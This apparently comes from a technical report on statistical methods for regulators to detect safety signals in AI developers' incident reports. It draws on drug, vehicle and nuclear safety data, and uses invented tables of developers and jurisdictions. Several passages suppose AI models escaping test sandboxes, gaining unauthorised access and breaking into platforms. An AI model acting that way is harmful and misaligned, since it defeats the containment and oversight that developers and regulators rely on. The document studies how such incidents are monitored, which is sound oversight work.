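When A reports minor incidents more openly, its own excess of unauthorised access almost disappears and B looks worse. Fusaroli and colleagues call the effect on B background dilution, because unrelated reports lower the event's share of the comparison group. A burst of reports after publicity makes B look better. Both effects appeared in French drug data during the pandemic. *Impact of the vaccination against SARS-CoV-2* found that the wave of vaccine reports removed some flags, almost all for reactions related to the vaccines, and created others, mostly for unrelated reactions.

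Company policy can account for most of the reports about a product. In *When More Is Less*, Klein, Scholl and colleagues used text-mining to find "precautionary" reports about three products in the Dutch database. These reports gave no reason to think that the drug had caused the event, and many came from programmes in which companies stay in contact with seriously ill patients. Precautionary reports made up 89%, 79% and 59% of the reports for the three products, and death was the event they most often described.

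The three products had 293 flags with the precautionary reports included. Removing those reports eliminated 154 flags, including "euthanasia" and "hospice care", and revealed 29 new ones. Klein and colleagues judged that 21 of the new flags needed further evaluation. They had chosen products with many reported deaths, so the effect is probably smaller for a typical drug.

Klein and colleagues think the rules encourage this behaviour. Drug companies must report an event if they cannot rule out that the drug caused it, they have 15 days to report a serious one, and they face penalties if they don't. California's SB 53 also sets a 15-day deadline, and a cautious AI developer might likewise file anything that could qualify.

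Publicity can create a flag where there is no real effect. Up to 1998, the WHO database held one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with autism. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, then claimed a connection, and Fusaroli and colleagues found 42 such reports for 1999, against an expected 0.4. Flags for autism also spread to other vaccines.

Litigation can have a similar effect. In the American reports that Qi and colleagues analysed, the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil had an ROR of 157.9 for osteonecrosis, and lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the case reports. Among reports from health professionals, the ratio was 6.33. A lawsuit against one AI developer could bring in a wave of reports about it, and those reports would become part of the comparison group for every other developer.

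### How the US road-safety agency used makers' reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) screens a database much like the one an AI regulator would have. Vehicle makers send it quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims and other possible signs of a defect, along with individual reports of deaths and injuries. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) examined how the agency had used these data before General Motors began recalling cars in 2014 for a faulty ignition switch, which could turn off while the car was moving and disable its air bags. By the time of the audit, the company's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

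Makers had to sort incidents into 24 broad codes, although the agency noted that an average vehicle may have over 15,000 components. A fault in an air bag part inside a seat could go under air bags, seats or the electrical system. When makers asked which code to use, agency staff let them decide. General Motors had two similar reports of a knee knocking the key and stopping the engine. It put one under engine cooling and the other under electrical. Agency staff also told the auditors that some makers wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire". The investigative chiefs considered the resulting counts of little use.

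The agency relied on what its director of defects investigation called the "honor system" and had never used its power to inspect makers' records. Officials knew that one maker was "conservative" in its reporting. In late 2011 or early 2012, two agency employees called the company about inconsistencies between its filings and deaths and injuries connected with an air bag recall. The agency took no enforcement action until October 2014, when the maker disclosed that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. Until then, comparing makers by their filings would have made this one look better and the others look worse than they should have.

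The agency ran four statistical tests on the aggregate counts but had no consistent base case, a model of what the results would look like without defects, so it could not tell chance patterns from real ones. The auditors recommended that it determine which scores were statistically significant and regularly test its methods on held-out data. Shuffling the event labels would give an AI regulator such a base case.

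Comparison with other cars also gave false reassurance. In November 2007 the agency considered investigating air bags that had failed to open in the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion. One of its investigators argued against an investigation because the two cars drew complaints about as often as similar vehicles. In 2010 a screener suggested another look but dropped the idea when the investigator found that the complaint rate was falling.

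The agency already had better evidence in its files. In June 2007 General Motors had sent it a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash, which concluded that the ignition switch had moved out of position and prevented the air bags from opening. Two agency employees read the file without noting the connection. For a regulator with reports from only a few AI developers, the Cobalt case is a strong reason not to close an inquiry just because one developer's ratio is close to 1, since the other developers may have the same fault or report their incidents more completely.

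### Leaving out one developer at a time

The most direct remedy for masking is to recalculate every ratio with each of the other developers removed in turn. If the rule flags a pair only when one particular developer is removed, the pair may be a masked association. The recalculation also shows which flags disappear when one developer is removed. Reviewers should know that these flags depend on that company's filings.

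In the variant where A files half the reports, B's PRR is close to 0.9 in the full pool and 4.0 without A. Removing A reveals the masking, but B's four reports are still weak evidence. Without A, Fisher's test gives them a p-value of 7.6%, which is not significant even before correcting for the several removals tried. With six developers and eight event types, each of the 48 pairs has five possible removals, which would add 240 ratios. The analyst should therefore include the removals in every shuffle and count the flags that the whole procedure raises by chance.

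Removing a developer also makes the comparison group smaller. In the original pool, B's two reports of unauthorised access give a PRR of 1.9. Without A the PRR is 8.0, but the comparison group then contains only one report of the event, and one more would halve the ratio. If two large developers both file many reports of the event, removing one still leaves the other to mask signals from the rest. The analyst could remove developers in pairs, with 15 possible pairs among six developers, but each removal would leave even fewer reports.

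Harpaz and colleagues recommend regression, which adjusts for the other products associated with an event. They found that it reduces masking but doesn't eliminate it. Regression is useful in drug databases because one report can name several drugs. When each AI report names a single developer, it would add little, because adjusting B's ROR for A gives the same result as leaving out A's reports, apart from any shrinkage.

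Removing a developer from the comparison cannot reveal an industry-wide increase, because the remaining developers have changed too. It also cannot show which developers' filings are normal. B's PRR of 4.0 is a fair measure only if the four small developers report unauthorised access as fully as B does. If they leave most of it unreported while A and B report nearly all of it, the full comparison may be closer to the truth.

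### Comparing a developer with its own past

An analyst can also compare a developer's reports with its own reports from an earlier period. Lasting differences between companies in what they file then don't affect the comparison, and an industry-wide increase becomes visible because the baseline doesn't depend on what other developers report.

Such comparisons quickly run short of data. Suppose the original invented pool covers one year, and reports of unauthorised access double the next year, from five to ten at developer A and from eight to 16 across all developers. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, each of these reports would be equally likely to fall in either year. A rise at least as steep as A's would then occur by chance 15% of the time, and one at least as steep as the combined rise about 8%. The combined count is the stronger evidence, so the analyst should track it as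 well as each developer's count. The analyst would also need usage figures to tell whether the models became riskier or people used them more.

The comparison also assumes the company's filing habits haven't changed. Fusaroli and colleagues recommend checking sudden changes against the dates of regulatory warnings and lawsuits. An AI regulator could ask each developer to report changes in its filing policy and monitoring, and could sort incidents by when they happened instead of when they were filed. If a news story prompts a company to search its old logs, many of the new reports will describe incidents from before the story. A sudden rise in incidents that happened after a model's release would be more worrying. A fall needs the same scrutiny, since the drop in complaints about the Cobalt in 2010 did not mean its ignition switch was safe.

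### Looking for a comparator outside the pool

The analyst could widen the comparison to other AI systems by using a public incident database, but its entries come through journalists and volunteers, whereas the regulator's reports come mostly from developers. A difference in event types might reflect only what each group notices. Comparing a developer with its closest rivals could hide a real problem. Fusaroli and colleagues found 70 reports of anaemia after tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, where 23 were expected. When they restricted the comparison to leukaemia patients, who often have anaemia anyway, they found 33 reports where 36 were expected. The restriction made the patients more alike, but it also left a comparison group full of other drugs associated with anaemia, which could have masked a real effect.

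Outside sources are more useful for checking how completely companies file. For each incident that researchers, victims or journalists discover, the regulator can look for a matching report from the developer. NHTSA staff noticed the gaps in one maker's filings in much this way, by comparing them with deaths and injuries connected with a recall. A developer that reported two of eight such incidents probably reports less fully than one that reported seven of eight, and the analyst should be wary of comparing their disproportionality ratios. This is only a rough measure, because incidents that become public may not be typical of the rest.

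Comparing reports with those from another country can reveal a local wave of reporting. Qi and colleagues compared tenofovir's ROR of 157.9 in the United States with 6.24 in Canada, based on only three cases, and 10.5 in Japan, based on 18. Lawyers had filed almost none of the Canadian reports. Both foreign ratios were much closer to the American ratio for health professionals, which supports the explanation that litigation had inflated the overall American ratio. An AI regulator could do the same after a lawsuit in California, provided that the other country's reporting rules also cover the incidents. But mostly the same companies would be filing there, so the second pool would not add new developers for comparison.

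## Pooling jurisdictions with a hierarchical model

A regulator with too few reports could combine them with other regulators' reports. But adding the tables together cell by cell can flag a developer even when no developer is unusual in any jurisdiction.

### What happens when tables are added

In this invented example, two reporting regimes hold 120 reports between them.

| Invented example | Reports from A | A's reports of unauthorised access | Reports from others | Others' reports of unauthorised access | PRR |
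|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime 1 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Regime 2 | 20 | 1 | 60 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Merged | 50 | 16 | 70 | 8 | 2.8 |

Developer A has the same share of reports about unauthorised access as every other developer within each regime, half in regime 1 and one in twenty in regime 2. But in the merged table, A has a PRR of 2.8 and a corrected chi-squared of 6.5, which is enough for a flag by the customary rule. The lower bound of the ROR's interval is 1.4, so the ROR also flags the pair.

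The merged ratio is high because 60% of A's reports come from the regime where reports of unauthorised access are common, while 86% of the other developers' reports come from the regime where they are rare. The merged table therefore mostly compares two reporting laws. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and in its full form merging reverses the direction of the comparison. If A had filed 13 reports of unauthorised access in regime 1 and none in regime 2, its share would be lower than the other developers' in both regimes, but its merged PRR would still be 2.3.

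Merging the tables from different regimes can also hide an excess. Suppose that in one regime, unauthorised access makes up 8 of A's 10 reports and 12 of the others' 30. In a second regime, it makes up 6 of A's 60 reports and 1 of the others' 20. A's PRR is 2.0 in each regime but 0.77 in the merged table.

Pooled AI filings are prone to both errors. Each law has its own reporting threshold, so the mix of event types differs between regimes, and a developer that offers few products in Europe will file mostly in the United States.

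### Stratified expected counts

The simplest fix is stratification, in which the analyst calculates A's expected count separately in each regime and adds the results. In the first example, regime 1 gives 30 × 20 / 40 = 15 and regime 2 gives 20 × 4 / 80 = 1. The total of 16 equals A's observed count, so the stratified O/E is 1.0. The merged table gives an expected count of 10. Any shuffling of event labels should also stay within each regime.

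Some regimes contribute nothing to a stratified comparison. If A is the only company that files in a regime, its expected count there equals its observed count. If nobody in the regime has reported the event, both counts are zero. Splitting a small pool into many strata can therefore discard much of its information.

Drug analysts also use subgrouping, which calculates a separate ratio in each stratum and flags a pair if any ratio passes the threshold. *Performance of subgrouped proportional reporting ratios* (2023) tested this on American reports. Subgrouping found 78 signals by age, 67 by sex and 50 by the seriousness of the event, compared with 58 in the undivided table. Age gave the best ranking of real signals against false ones, but its score of 0.468 was below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. Subgrouping is riskier with 60 reports, because each stratum adds another opportunity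 for a flag to arise by chance.

### A separate ratio for each jurisdiction

A stratified total gives one ratio for all the regimes together. If a developer's ratio really is higher in one place than in another, the total conceals it, and an official in New York may want an estimate for New York. A hierarchical model provides one. It gives each jurisdiction its own ratio and assumes that these ratios come from a shared distribution, so that data from one jurisdiction can inform the estimate for another. Statisticians call this borrowing strength. For jurisdiction j, the model is

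O_j ~ Poisson(E_j × exp(θ_j))

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The first line is the IC's Poisson model, with the true ratio written as exp(θ_j). In the second line, the logarithms of the true ratios, θ_j, follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The heterogeneity τ measures how much the true ratios differ between jurisdictions.

The heterogeneity, τ, determines how much each jurisdiction's estimate depends on reports from the others. If τ is zero, all jurisdictions have the same ratio and the model merges their data. If τ is very large, each estimate depends almost entirely on the jurisdiction's own reports. Values in between give partial pooling, which moves each estimate part of the way towards the average.

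The table below splits the original invented pool of 60 reports among three jurisdictions, as if New York's law were already producing filings.

| Invented split | All reports | From A | On unauthorised access | Both (O) | Expected (E) | O/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 3.75 |
| EU | 20 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| New York | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

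Simpson's paradox does not distort the result here. The stratified expected counts add up to 2.0, the same as in the merged table. Shuffling within jurisdictions gives A five or more reports of unauthorised access 2.0% of the time, compared with 1.9% for the merged pool.

Analyzing New York separately gives an imprecise estimate. Its ratio is zero, but with an expected count of 0.3, a count of zero would occur 74% of the time if A had no excess and 47% of the time if A's true ratio were 2.5. The exact 95% interval for New York's ratio runs from 0 to 12. Merging the jurisdictions instead gives New York a ratio of 2.5, based entirely on reports from elsewhere.

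Partial pooling gives something in between. The model above has no simple formula for its estimates, so analysts fit it with software that draws thousands of plausible values for μ, τ and the ratios. A gamma prior centred on the merged ratio of 2.5 is a convenient stand-in, because it allows the calculation by hand:

estimate = (shape + O) / (shape / 2.5 + E)

As with the IC's prior, the shape acts as a number of imaginary reports. A shape of 10 adds ten imaginary reports to each jurisdiction, twice as many as A's five real reports. The second column below gives the τ that would produce about the same spread of ratios as each shape.

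| Shape | Approximate τ | California | EU | New York | 95% interval for New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.001 to 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.2 to 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 to 4.0 |

New York's estimate ranges from 1.0 to 2.3, depending on the prior. In the last row, the whole interval lies above 1, so the usual rule would flag A in New York even though nobody there has reported A for unauthorised access.

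That flag arises partly because the shortcut treats the average ratio of 2.5 as known. The ratio is based on five reports, and its exact interval runs from 0.8 to 5.8. The full model estimates μ along with everything else, which would widen New York's interval. The result would still depend on τ, because three jurisdictions provide very little information about how much jurisdictions differ. The three observed counts are four times as probable with a shape of 10 as with a shape of 0.5, and only 1.6 times as probable as with a shape of 2. The analyst's prior for τ therefore largely determines the result.

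### Choosing a prior for heterogeneity

With few groups, a "noninformative" prior does not avoid this choice, although statisticians once hoped it would leave the answer to the data. Gelman (2006) showed why in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, using the example of programmes in eight schools that coached pupils for a university entrance test. A uniform prior, which treats every value of the heterogeneity as equally plausible, gave sensible results with all eight schools. With only the first three, it led to implausibly high values, and the model would have borrowed too little. With one or two groups, a uniform prior in effect makes the heterogeneity infinite, so the model borrows nothing, whatever the data.

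Gelman suggested that the trouble begins below about five groups. California, New York, Illinois and the EU make four.

For such cases Gelman recommended a half-Cauchy prior, a curve that is highest at zero and falls away slowly, with its scale set a little above the heterogeneity the analyst expects. Gelman advised against the inverse-gamma prior, then a common default in software examples, because its results depend heavily on an arbitrary small number the user has to choose. *On the half-Cauchy prior for a global scale parameter* (2011) also argued for replacing the inverse-gamma with the half-Cauchy as a default. In a later post on Gelman's site, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters* (2018), the preference had shifted to a half-normal prior with scale 1, the positive half of a normal curve, which falls away much faster.

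The choice between a half-normal and a half-Cauchy prior matters for ratios. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, compared priors that all had a median of 1. The half-normal put 95% of its probability below 2.9, and the half-Cauchy below 12.7. A difference of 12.7 between two jurisdictions on the natural-log scale means that one ratio is more than 300,000 times the other.

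*Mode-Matched Inverse Gamma Priors for Variance Components in Bayesian Multilevel Models* (2025) proposes keeping the inverse-gamma prior but having the analyst set its peak at a plausible value. It recommends comparing the results with those from another family of priors. Like the earlier work, it advises against extremely uninformative priors when groups are few.

An analyst can judge which values of τ are plausible by converting them into ratios, as Röver and colleagues do:

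| τ | Range that holds 95% of jurisdictions' ratios | Typical gap between two jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 to 1.2 times the central value | 1.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.38 to 2.7 times | 1.6-fold |
| 1.0 | 0.14 to 7.1 times | 2.6-fold |
| 2.0 | 0.02 to 50 times | 6.7-fold |

For odds ratios from clinical trials, they suggest a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5, which has a median of 0.34 and leaves about a 5% chance that τ exceeds 1. Doubling the scale raises the median to 0.67 and that chance to 32%. Both priors are reasonable. In the invented split, the narrower prior's median is close to the τ that gave New York an estimate of 2.3, and the wider prior's median is close to the τ that gave 1.8.

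Medical statisticians can check their priors against past reviews. Röver and colleagues cite an analysis of Cochrane reviews, which combine clinical trials of the same treatment, that found a median τ of 0.28 and a 95th percentile of 1.16. No archive shows how much incident ratios for one AI developer vary between regulators.

The ceiling on O/E helps somewhat in choosing a prior for τ. A files 20% of the reports in California and 30% in both the EU and New York, so its O/E cannot exceed 5 in California or 3.3 in the other two. With an average of 2.5, a τ of 1 would allow ratios up to about 18, which is a reason to prefer the narrower prior, at least when modeling O/E.

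Röver and colleagues say that overestimating τ is often the less harmful mistake, because it moves the model towards separate analyses. This is reasonable for a clinical trial, where the danger is claiming an effect on borrowed evidence. A safety regulator also has to worry about missing a harm. Too large a τ leaves New York's estimate at 1.0, and officials there might dismiss a problem that California has already seen. The analyst should show reviewers the estimates under at least two priors, and plot the prior and posterior distributions of τ. If the two distributions look the same, which Röver and colleagues warn can happen with few studies, the analyst should describe the heterogeneity as an assumption.

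### Priors that can stop borrowing

A hierarchical model pulls every jurisdiction's estimate towards the average, even when that jurisdiction really is different. Newer methods pull an estimate less when the jurisdiction's data differ from the rest. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) identifies 218 methods for using data from one population to draw conclusions about another. Most come from medicine, where researchers want to use adult trials to learn about children, for example.

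One of these is the robust meta-analytic-predictive prior, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014. The analyst first uses the other jurisdictions to predict the ratio in the one of interest, and then mixes that prediction with a vague prior:

prior = w × (prediction from the other jurisdictions) + (1 − w) × (vague prior)

The weight w is the analyst's initial confidence that the other jurisdictions are relevant. The part that better predicted the actual count then gains weight, as in the EBGM's mixture.

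For New York, the prediction can be a gamma distribution with shape 10 centred on 2.9, the combined ratio for California and the EU. The vague part can be the IC's prior, which is centred on 1. The table gives New York's estimated ratio in the original case and in a case where New York has ten times as much evidence and A still has no reports of unauthorised access.

| New York's data | Prediction only | Mixture, w = 0.8 | Mixture, w = 0.5 | Vague prior only |
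|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 reports, 0.3 expected | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 reports, 3 expected | 1.6 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

With three reports expected and none received, the mixture's weight on the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.02, and the estimate for New York drops to 0.17. A prior without the vague part would still give New York an estimate of 1.6. With only 0.3 reports expected, there is too little evidence to change the weight much. It falls from 0.8 to 0.68, and the estimate mainly reflects the analyst's choice of w.

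The exchangeable/non-exchangeable model, or EXNEX, extends the idea to all the jurisdictions at once. Neuenschwander and colleagues published it in 2016, and researchers often use it in basket trials, which test one treatment in several groups of patients. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) sets it out as follows, with k for the group:

- with probability q_k, θ_k comes from the shared distribution, Normal(μ, σ²);
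- with probability 1 − q_k, θ_k comes from the group's own prior, Normal(m_k, v_k).

Here σ has the same role as τ. If California's law covers only the most serious incidents, the analyst could allow for this in advance by giving California a lower q than the others. But the analyst has to choose each q, and *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) notes that researchers often know little or nothing beforehand about whether the groups are exchangeable. With three jurisdictions, EXNEX requires the analyst to choose more settings than there are counts to check them against.

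A power prior is easier to explain to officials because it counts each outside report as a fixed fraction of a report. If California's and the EU's reports count half, New York's estimate is (0 + 2.5) / (0.3 + 0.85), or 2.2. If they count a tenth, it is 1.1. Wang and colleagues praise the method's simplicity but point out that a large enough set of outside reports will dominate the estimate even if each report gets little weight. A hierarchical model limits that influence. A million Californian reports would give a precise estimate of California's ratio, but New York's could still differ from it by an amount that depends on τ.

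Wang and colleagues also describe a 2007 proposal by Hsiao and colleagues for drugs already approved in one region and under review in another. The regulator in the new region would fix the mixture weight in advance. AI regulators could do the same, so that nobody could accuse them of choosing a weight because it produced a flag.

### Borrowing between similar event types

An analyst can also borrow information across the columns of the table. If a developer has an excess of sandbox escapes, a slight excess of unauthorised access becomes more believable, because the two failures may have a common cause.

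In *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) tested this on 69 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2015 and 2016. They screened reports up to the end of 2019 to see whether a method could find reactions before they were added to the drug's label.

For each drug and reaction, they built a robust prior from the same drug's ICs for similar reactions. They computed the similarity of two reactions, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the reactions' positions in medical dictionaries, and ignored scores below 0.3. Reactions influenced the prior more if they were more similar or had more precise estimates. The highest similarity score served as the mixture weight w, so a reaction with no closely similar reactions borrowed little.

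They compared this with the ordinary IC and with a version that borrowed equally from every reaction in the same broad group of MedDRA, the drug agencies' dictionary. Sensitivity is the share of later label additions that a method flagged in time, and specificity is the share of unrelated reactions that it did not flag. Youden's index is their sum minus 1, so it is 0 for a useless method and 1 for a perfect one.

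| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC without borrowing | 50.1% | 74.9% | 0.250 |
| Borrowing by similarity | 57.0% | 67.6% | 0.246 |
| Borrowing within the dictionary's groups | 55.6% | 66.9% | 0.225 |

Borrowing by similarity detected 165 reactions that the ordinary IC missed, and failed to detect three that the ordinary IC caught. It also flagged reactions about five months earlier on average. In one case, helped by reports of closely related conditions, it flagged mouth ulcers roughly two and a half years earlier. But it also raised more false flags, which nearly offset the gain in detection. When the researchers redrew the reference set at random many times, borrowing had the better Youden's index in only 24% of the draws.

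An agency could raise sensitivity at the expense of specificity just by lowering its threshold, so the overall figures are a weak argument for borrowing. The early results are a stronger argument, because borrowing by similarity had a higher Youden's index than the ordinary IC until mid-2018, while the drugs were new and reports were few. That period most resembles the position of an AI regulator. All five researchers worked for the drug company GSK, and they tested the method on the same data they had used to choose its settings.

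The dictionary's group for meningitis includes the common cold, so borrowing from that group diluted the signal. Borrowing by similarity score gave more weight to bacterial and aseptic meningitis. Borrowing from a poorly chosen group gave a lower Youden's index than not borrowing at all.

An expert would have to assign the similarity scores for AI incidents, preferably before seeing the counts. If secondary codes place one incident in both the sandbox escape and unauthorised access columns, borrowing between those columns uses the same incident twice.

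Evidence about one drug can help or mislead when assessing a related one. Huang and Chakraborty describe cerivastatin, a statin that left the American market within four years because it caused fatal muscle breakdown. Doctors recognised the problem early partly because they already knew that older statins could cause it. They also describe the painkiller rofecoxib, which was withdrawn because it raised the risk of heart disease. Celecoxib, a related drug, was also under suspicion until a ten-year trial with about 24,000 patients found its risk comparable to that of ibuprofen and naproxen. Borrowing from rofecoxib would have overstated celecoxib's risk.

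### How nuclear engineers estimate rare failures

Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate the rates of events that almost never happen at a single site. A plant may run a certain kind of pump for years without a failure, but it would be reckless to assume a failure rate of zero in a safety case. Engineers therefore combine the plant's record with those of other plants.

*Bayesian inference in probabilistic risk assessment*, a review of the methods, explains that analysts should model the variability between sources of data if they want to represent their total uncertainty. If they simply add up failures and operating hours across plants, they get a precise average that may be wrong for any particular plant. Early analysts used a procedure called two-stage Bayes, because computers could not yet fit a full hierarchical model easily:

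1. Use the other plants' records to estimate how failure rates vary between plants.
2. Take that distribution as the prior for the plant of interest, and update it with the plant's own failures and operating time.

The hierarchical model for jurisdictions follows the same logic, but nuclear analysts have much better data. The United States has more than 90 reactors, enough to estimate how much plants differ, and each plant can record how long its pumps ran. An AI regulator has three or four jurisdictions and calculates its expected counts from other companies' reports. The pumps are also separate machines, so a failure at one plant is usually a different event from a failure at another. The same review warns that the usual Poisson model is not valid if a failure rate changes over time, which is likely when developers replace their AI models every few months.

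### Several regulators, one set of models

All these methods assume that the jurisdictions are exchangeable: before looking at the counts, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher ratio in one jurisdiction than in another. They also assume that each jurisdiction's reports are separate evidence. Both assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

The laws differ in ways the analyst knows about beforehand. California did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of it. If A's incidents tend to be like this one, reported in the EU but not in California, A will have a higher ratio in the EU even though its models are the same in both places. In that case τ measures differences between laws more than differences in how AI systems behave. The analyst can reduce the problem by pooling only incidents that every participating law would cover, but this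 means discarding many reports.

Some of the heterogeneity arises only because the developer's share of reports differs between jurisdictions. If A's PRR were 5 in every jurisdiction, its O/E would be 2.8 where it files 20% of the reports, 2.3 where it files 30%, and 1.25 where it files 75%. A model of O/E would treat these as real differences between jurisdictions. The log odds ratio does not depend on the developer's share in this way, so it is better to model that, using a likelihood that holds the table's totals fixed.

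The most serious problem is that several regulators may receive reports of the same event. If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into a platform with customers in many countries, the developer may have to notify California, New York and the EU. An analyst who pools the three files will then have three reports of one event.

In the extreme case, all 60 of the original invented incidents would go to all three regulators. The pool would hold 180 reports, and A would have 15 reports of unauthorised access against an expected count of 6. Its ratio would still be 2.5, but the exact IC025 would rise from −0.39 to 0.43, so the IC would flag the pair even though no more incidents had occurred. A hierarchical model would make the problem worse because the three tables would be identical. The estimate of τ would fall towards zero, and the model would borrow as much as possible across jurisdictions.

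Partial overlap is more likely, and in a small pool it can be enough to weaken the evidence for a signal. In the invented split, suppose that A's two European reports describe incidents that A also reported to California. The pool then contains 58 distinct incidents, and A has three incidents of unauthorised access instead of five. The ratio falls only from 2.5 to 2.2, but the p-value from Fisher's exact test rises from 1.9% to 12%.

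The analyst should therefore match incidents across the files before pooling them. This would be easy if developers gave each incident one reference number and used it in every filing. Regulators that cannot share confidential reports could perhaps still exchange those numbers, along with the event type and the developer's name. The analyst could then assign each incident to a stratum by which regulators received it, such as California only, the EU only, or both, so that no incident appears twice.

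Without such numbers, the analyst can calculate a minimum and maximum number of incidents. If no file contains duplicates of its own, A's reports of unauthorised access describe at least three incidents (the largest number in any one file) and at most five. Reviewers should see the results for both the minimum and the maximum.

Removing duplicates does not make the remaining incidents fully independent, because some may share a cause. If a faulty release causes one break-in in California and another in Germany, the two incidents are good evidence that the release was dangerous, but weaker evidence that its developer is generally worse than its competitors.

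Pooling is likely to be more useful for harm to individual users than for break-ins during testing. Break-ins are few and attract attention everywhere, so every regulator whose law covers them may receive a report of the same break-in. But if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in France and another in California, each regulator may hear of only one case. Reports of such harm from several countries add information, but regulators will receive few of them under the current reporting thresholds.

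## Testing reports as they arrive against each developer's share of use

Reports from more jurisdictions come from the same few companies, so each developer's ratio still depends on what its competitors file. Usage figures provide another basis for comparison. A developer with a fifth of all AI use should account for about a fifth of the reports if its models are as safe as other companies' and it reports as readily.

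In the original invented pool, developer A filed five of the eight reports of unauthorised access. The table below shows how the interpretation of that count depends on A's share of use. The last column gives the probability that A would file at least five of the eight if its share of reports matched its share of use.

| A's share of use (invented) | Expected reports | Observed over expected | Chance of five or more |
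|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.0% |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.7% |
| 40% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 17% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1.25 | 36% |

The PRR, ROR and IC give the same result in all four cases because none of them includes exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened.

### What a count of reports contains

The three things that Mengesha and colleagues separate in a raw count multiply together:

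reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share of incidents reported

Suppose a developer's reports double in a year while use of its models triples. If it reported the same share of its incidents in both years, incidents per unit of use fell by a third. If it instead went from reporting a quarter of its incidents to reporting half, the rate fell by two-thirds. Judged by the count of reports alone, the models would appear to have become more dangerous.

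An incident rate, such as reports per million hours of use, doesn't depend on what other companies file, so it can show an increase in risk across the whole industry, which disproportionality analysis can't. But the rate still depends on the share of incidents that get reported, which usage figures don't measure.

### Estimating harm per use from public data

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for comparing two periods. The analyst first writes a question with four parts: who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure separately, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

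1. an authoritative source that records the quantity directly, such as mandatory crash reports;
2. a combination of partial sources;
3. a range from experts;
4. abstention, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. The method classifies a trend as "mitigating" if exposure is rising and harm per use is falling, and as "escalating" if both are rising. Two other categories cover falling exposure, and "unclassifiable" covers cases where the evidence doesn't establish the direction. The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means the true value is probably between half and double the estimate. A simulation then uses these factors to calculate a weight for each category.

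Their main case concerns chatbots and self-harm. No source counts the conversations in which US users seek such support, so they estimated the number from several sources. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. They divided these counts by OpenAI's share of web traffic to AI platforms and assumed that about 18% of users are American, which gave 34 million weekly US users across all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end. OpenAI had reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

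On these assumptions, relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations with a harmful response rose by two-thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to about 33%. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%.

The fall in harm per conversation follows from OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT's falling failure rate, which the calculation applies to every chatbot, so it is not an independent finding. Using one company's rate for all chatbots may be tolerable for a national trend, but the method can't be used to compare developers because it assumes that they all fail equally often.

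The evidence is better for driverless cars. Companies reported 537 crashes to the US road-safety agency in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles, and "mitigating" received a weight of 91%. But the 2025 mileage is extrapolated from an industry association's figures and from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator.

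Three other questions ended in abstention: AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For attacks and scams, the exposure is the number of attempts, and nobody records most of the failed ones. The harm figures were also poor. In one series, breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the sector rose by about 40%, probably because different organisations contributed data each year. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty measuring criminal misuse, however good its figures on ordinary use.

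### A check against mandatory reports

Driverless cars also allow a test of how useful public incident counts are without exposure data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news stories, with collision reports filed in California. The state requires every company testing such cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage each year, with penalties for those that don't comply.

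The two series barely matched. From January 2019 to February 2025, the public database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The monthly figures had a correlation of 0.12, which rose only to 0.20 after allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage, and the higher figure was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used each series separately to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

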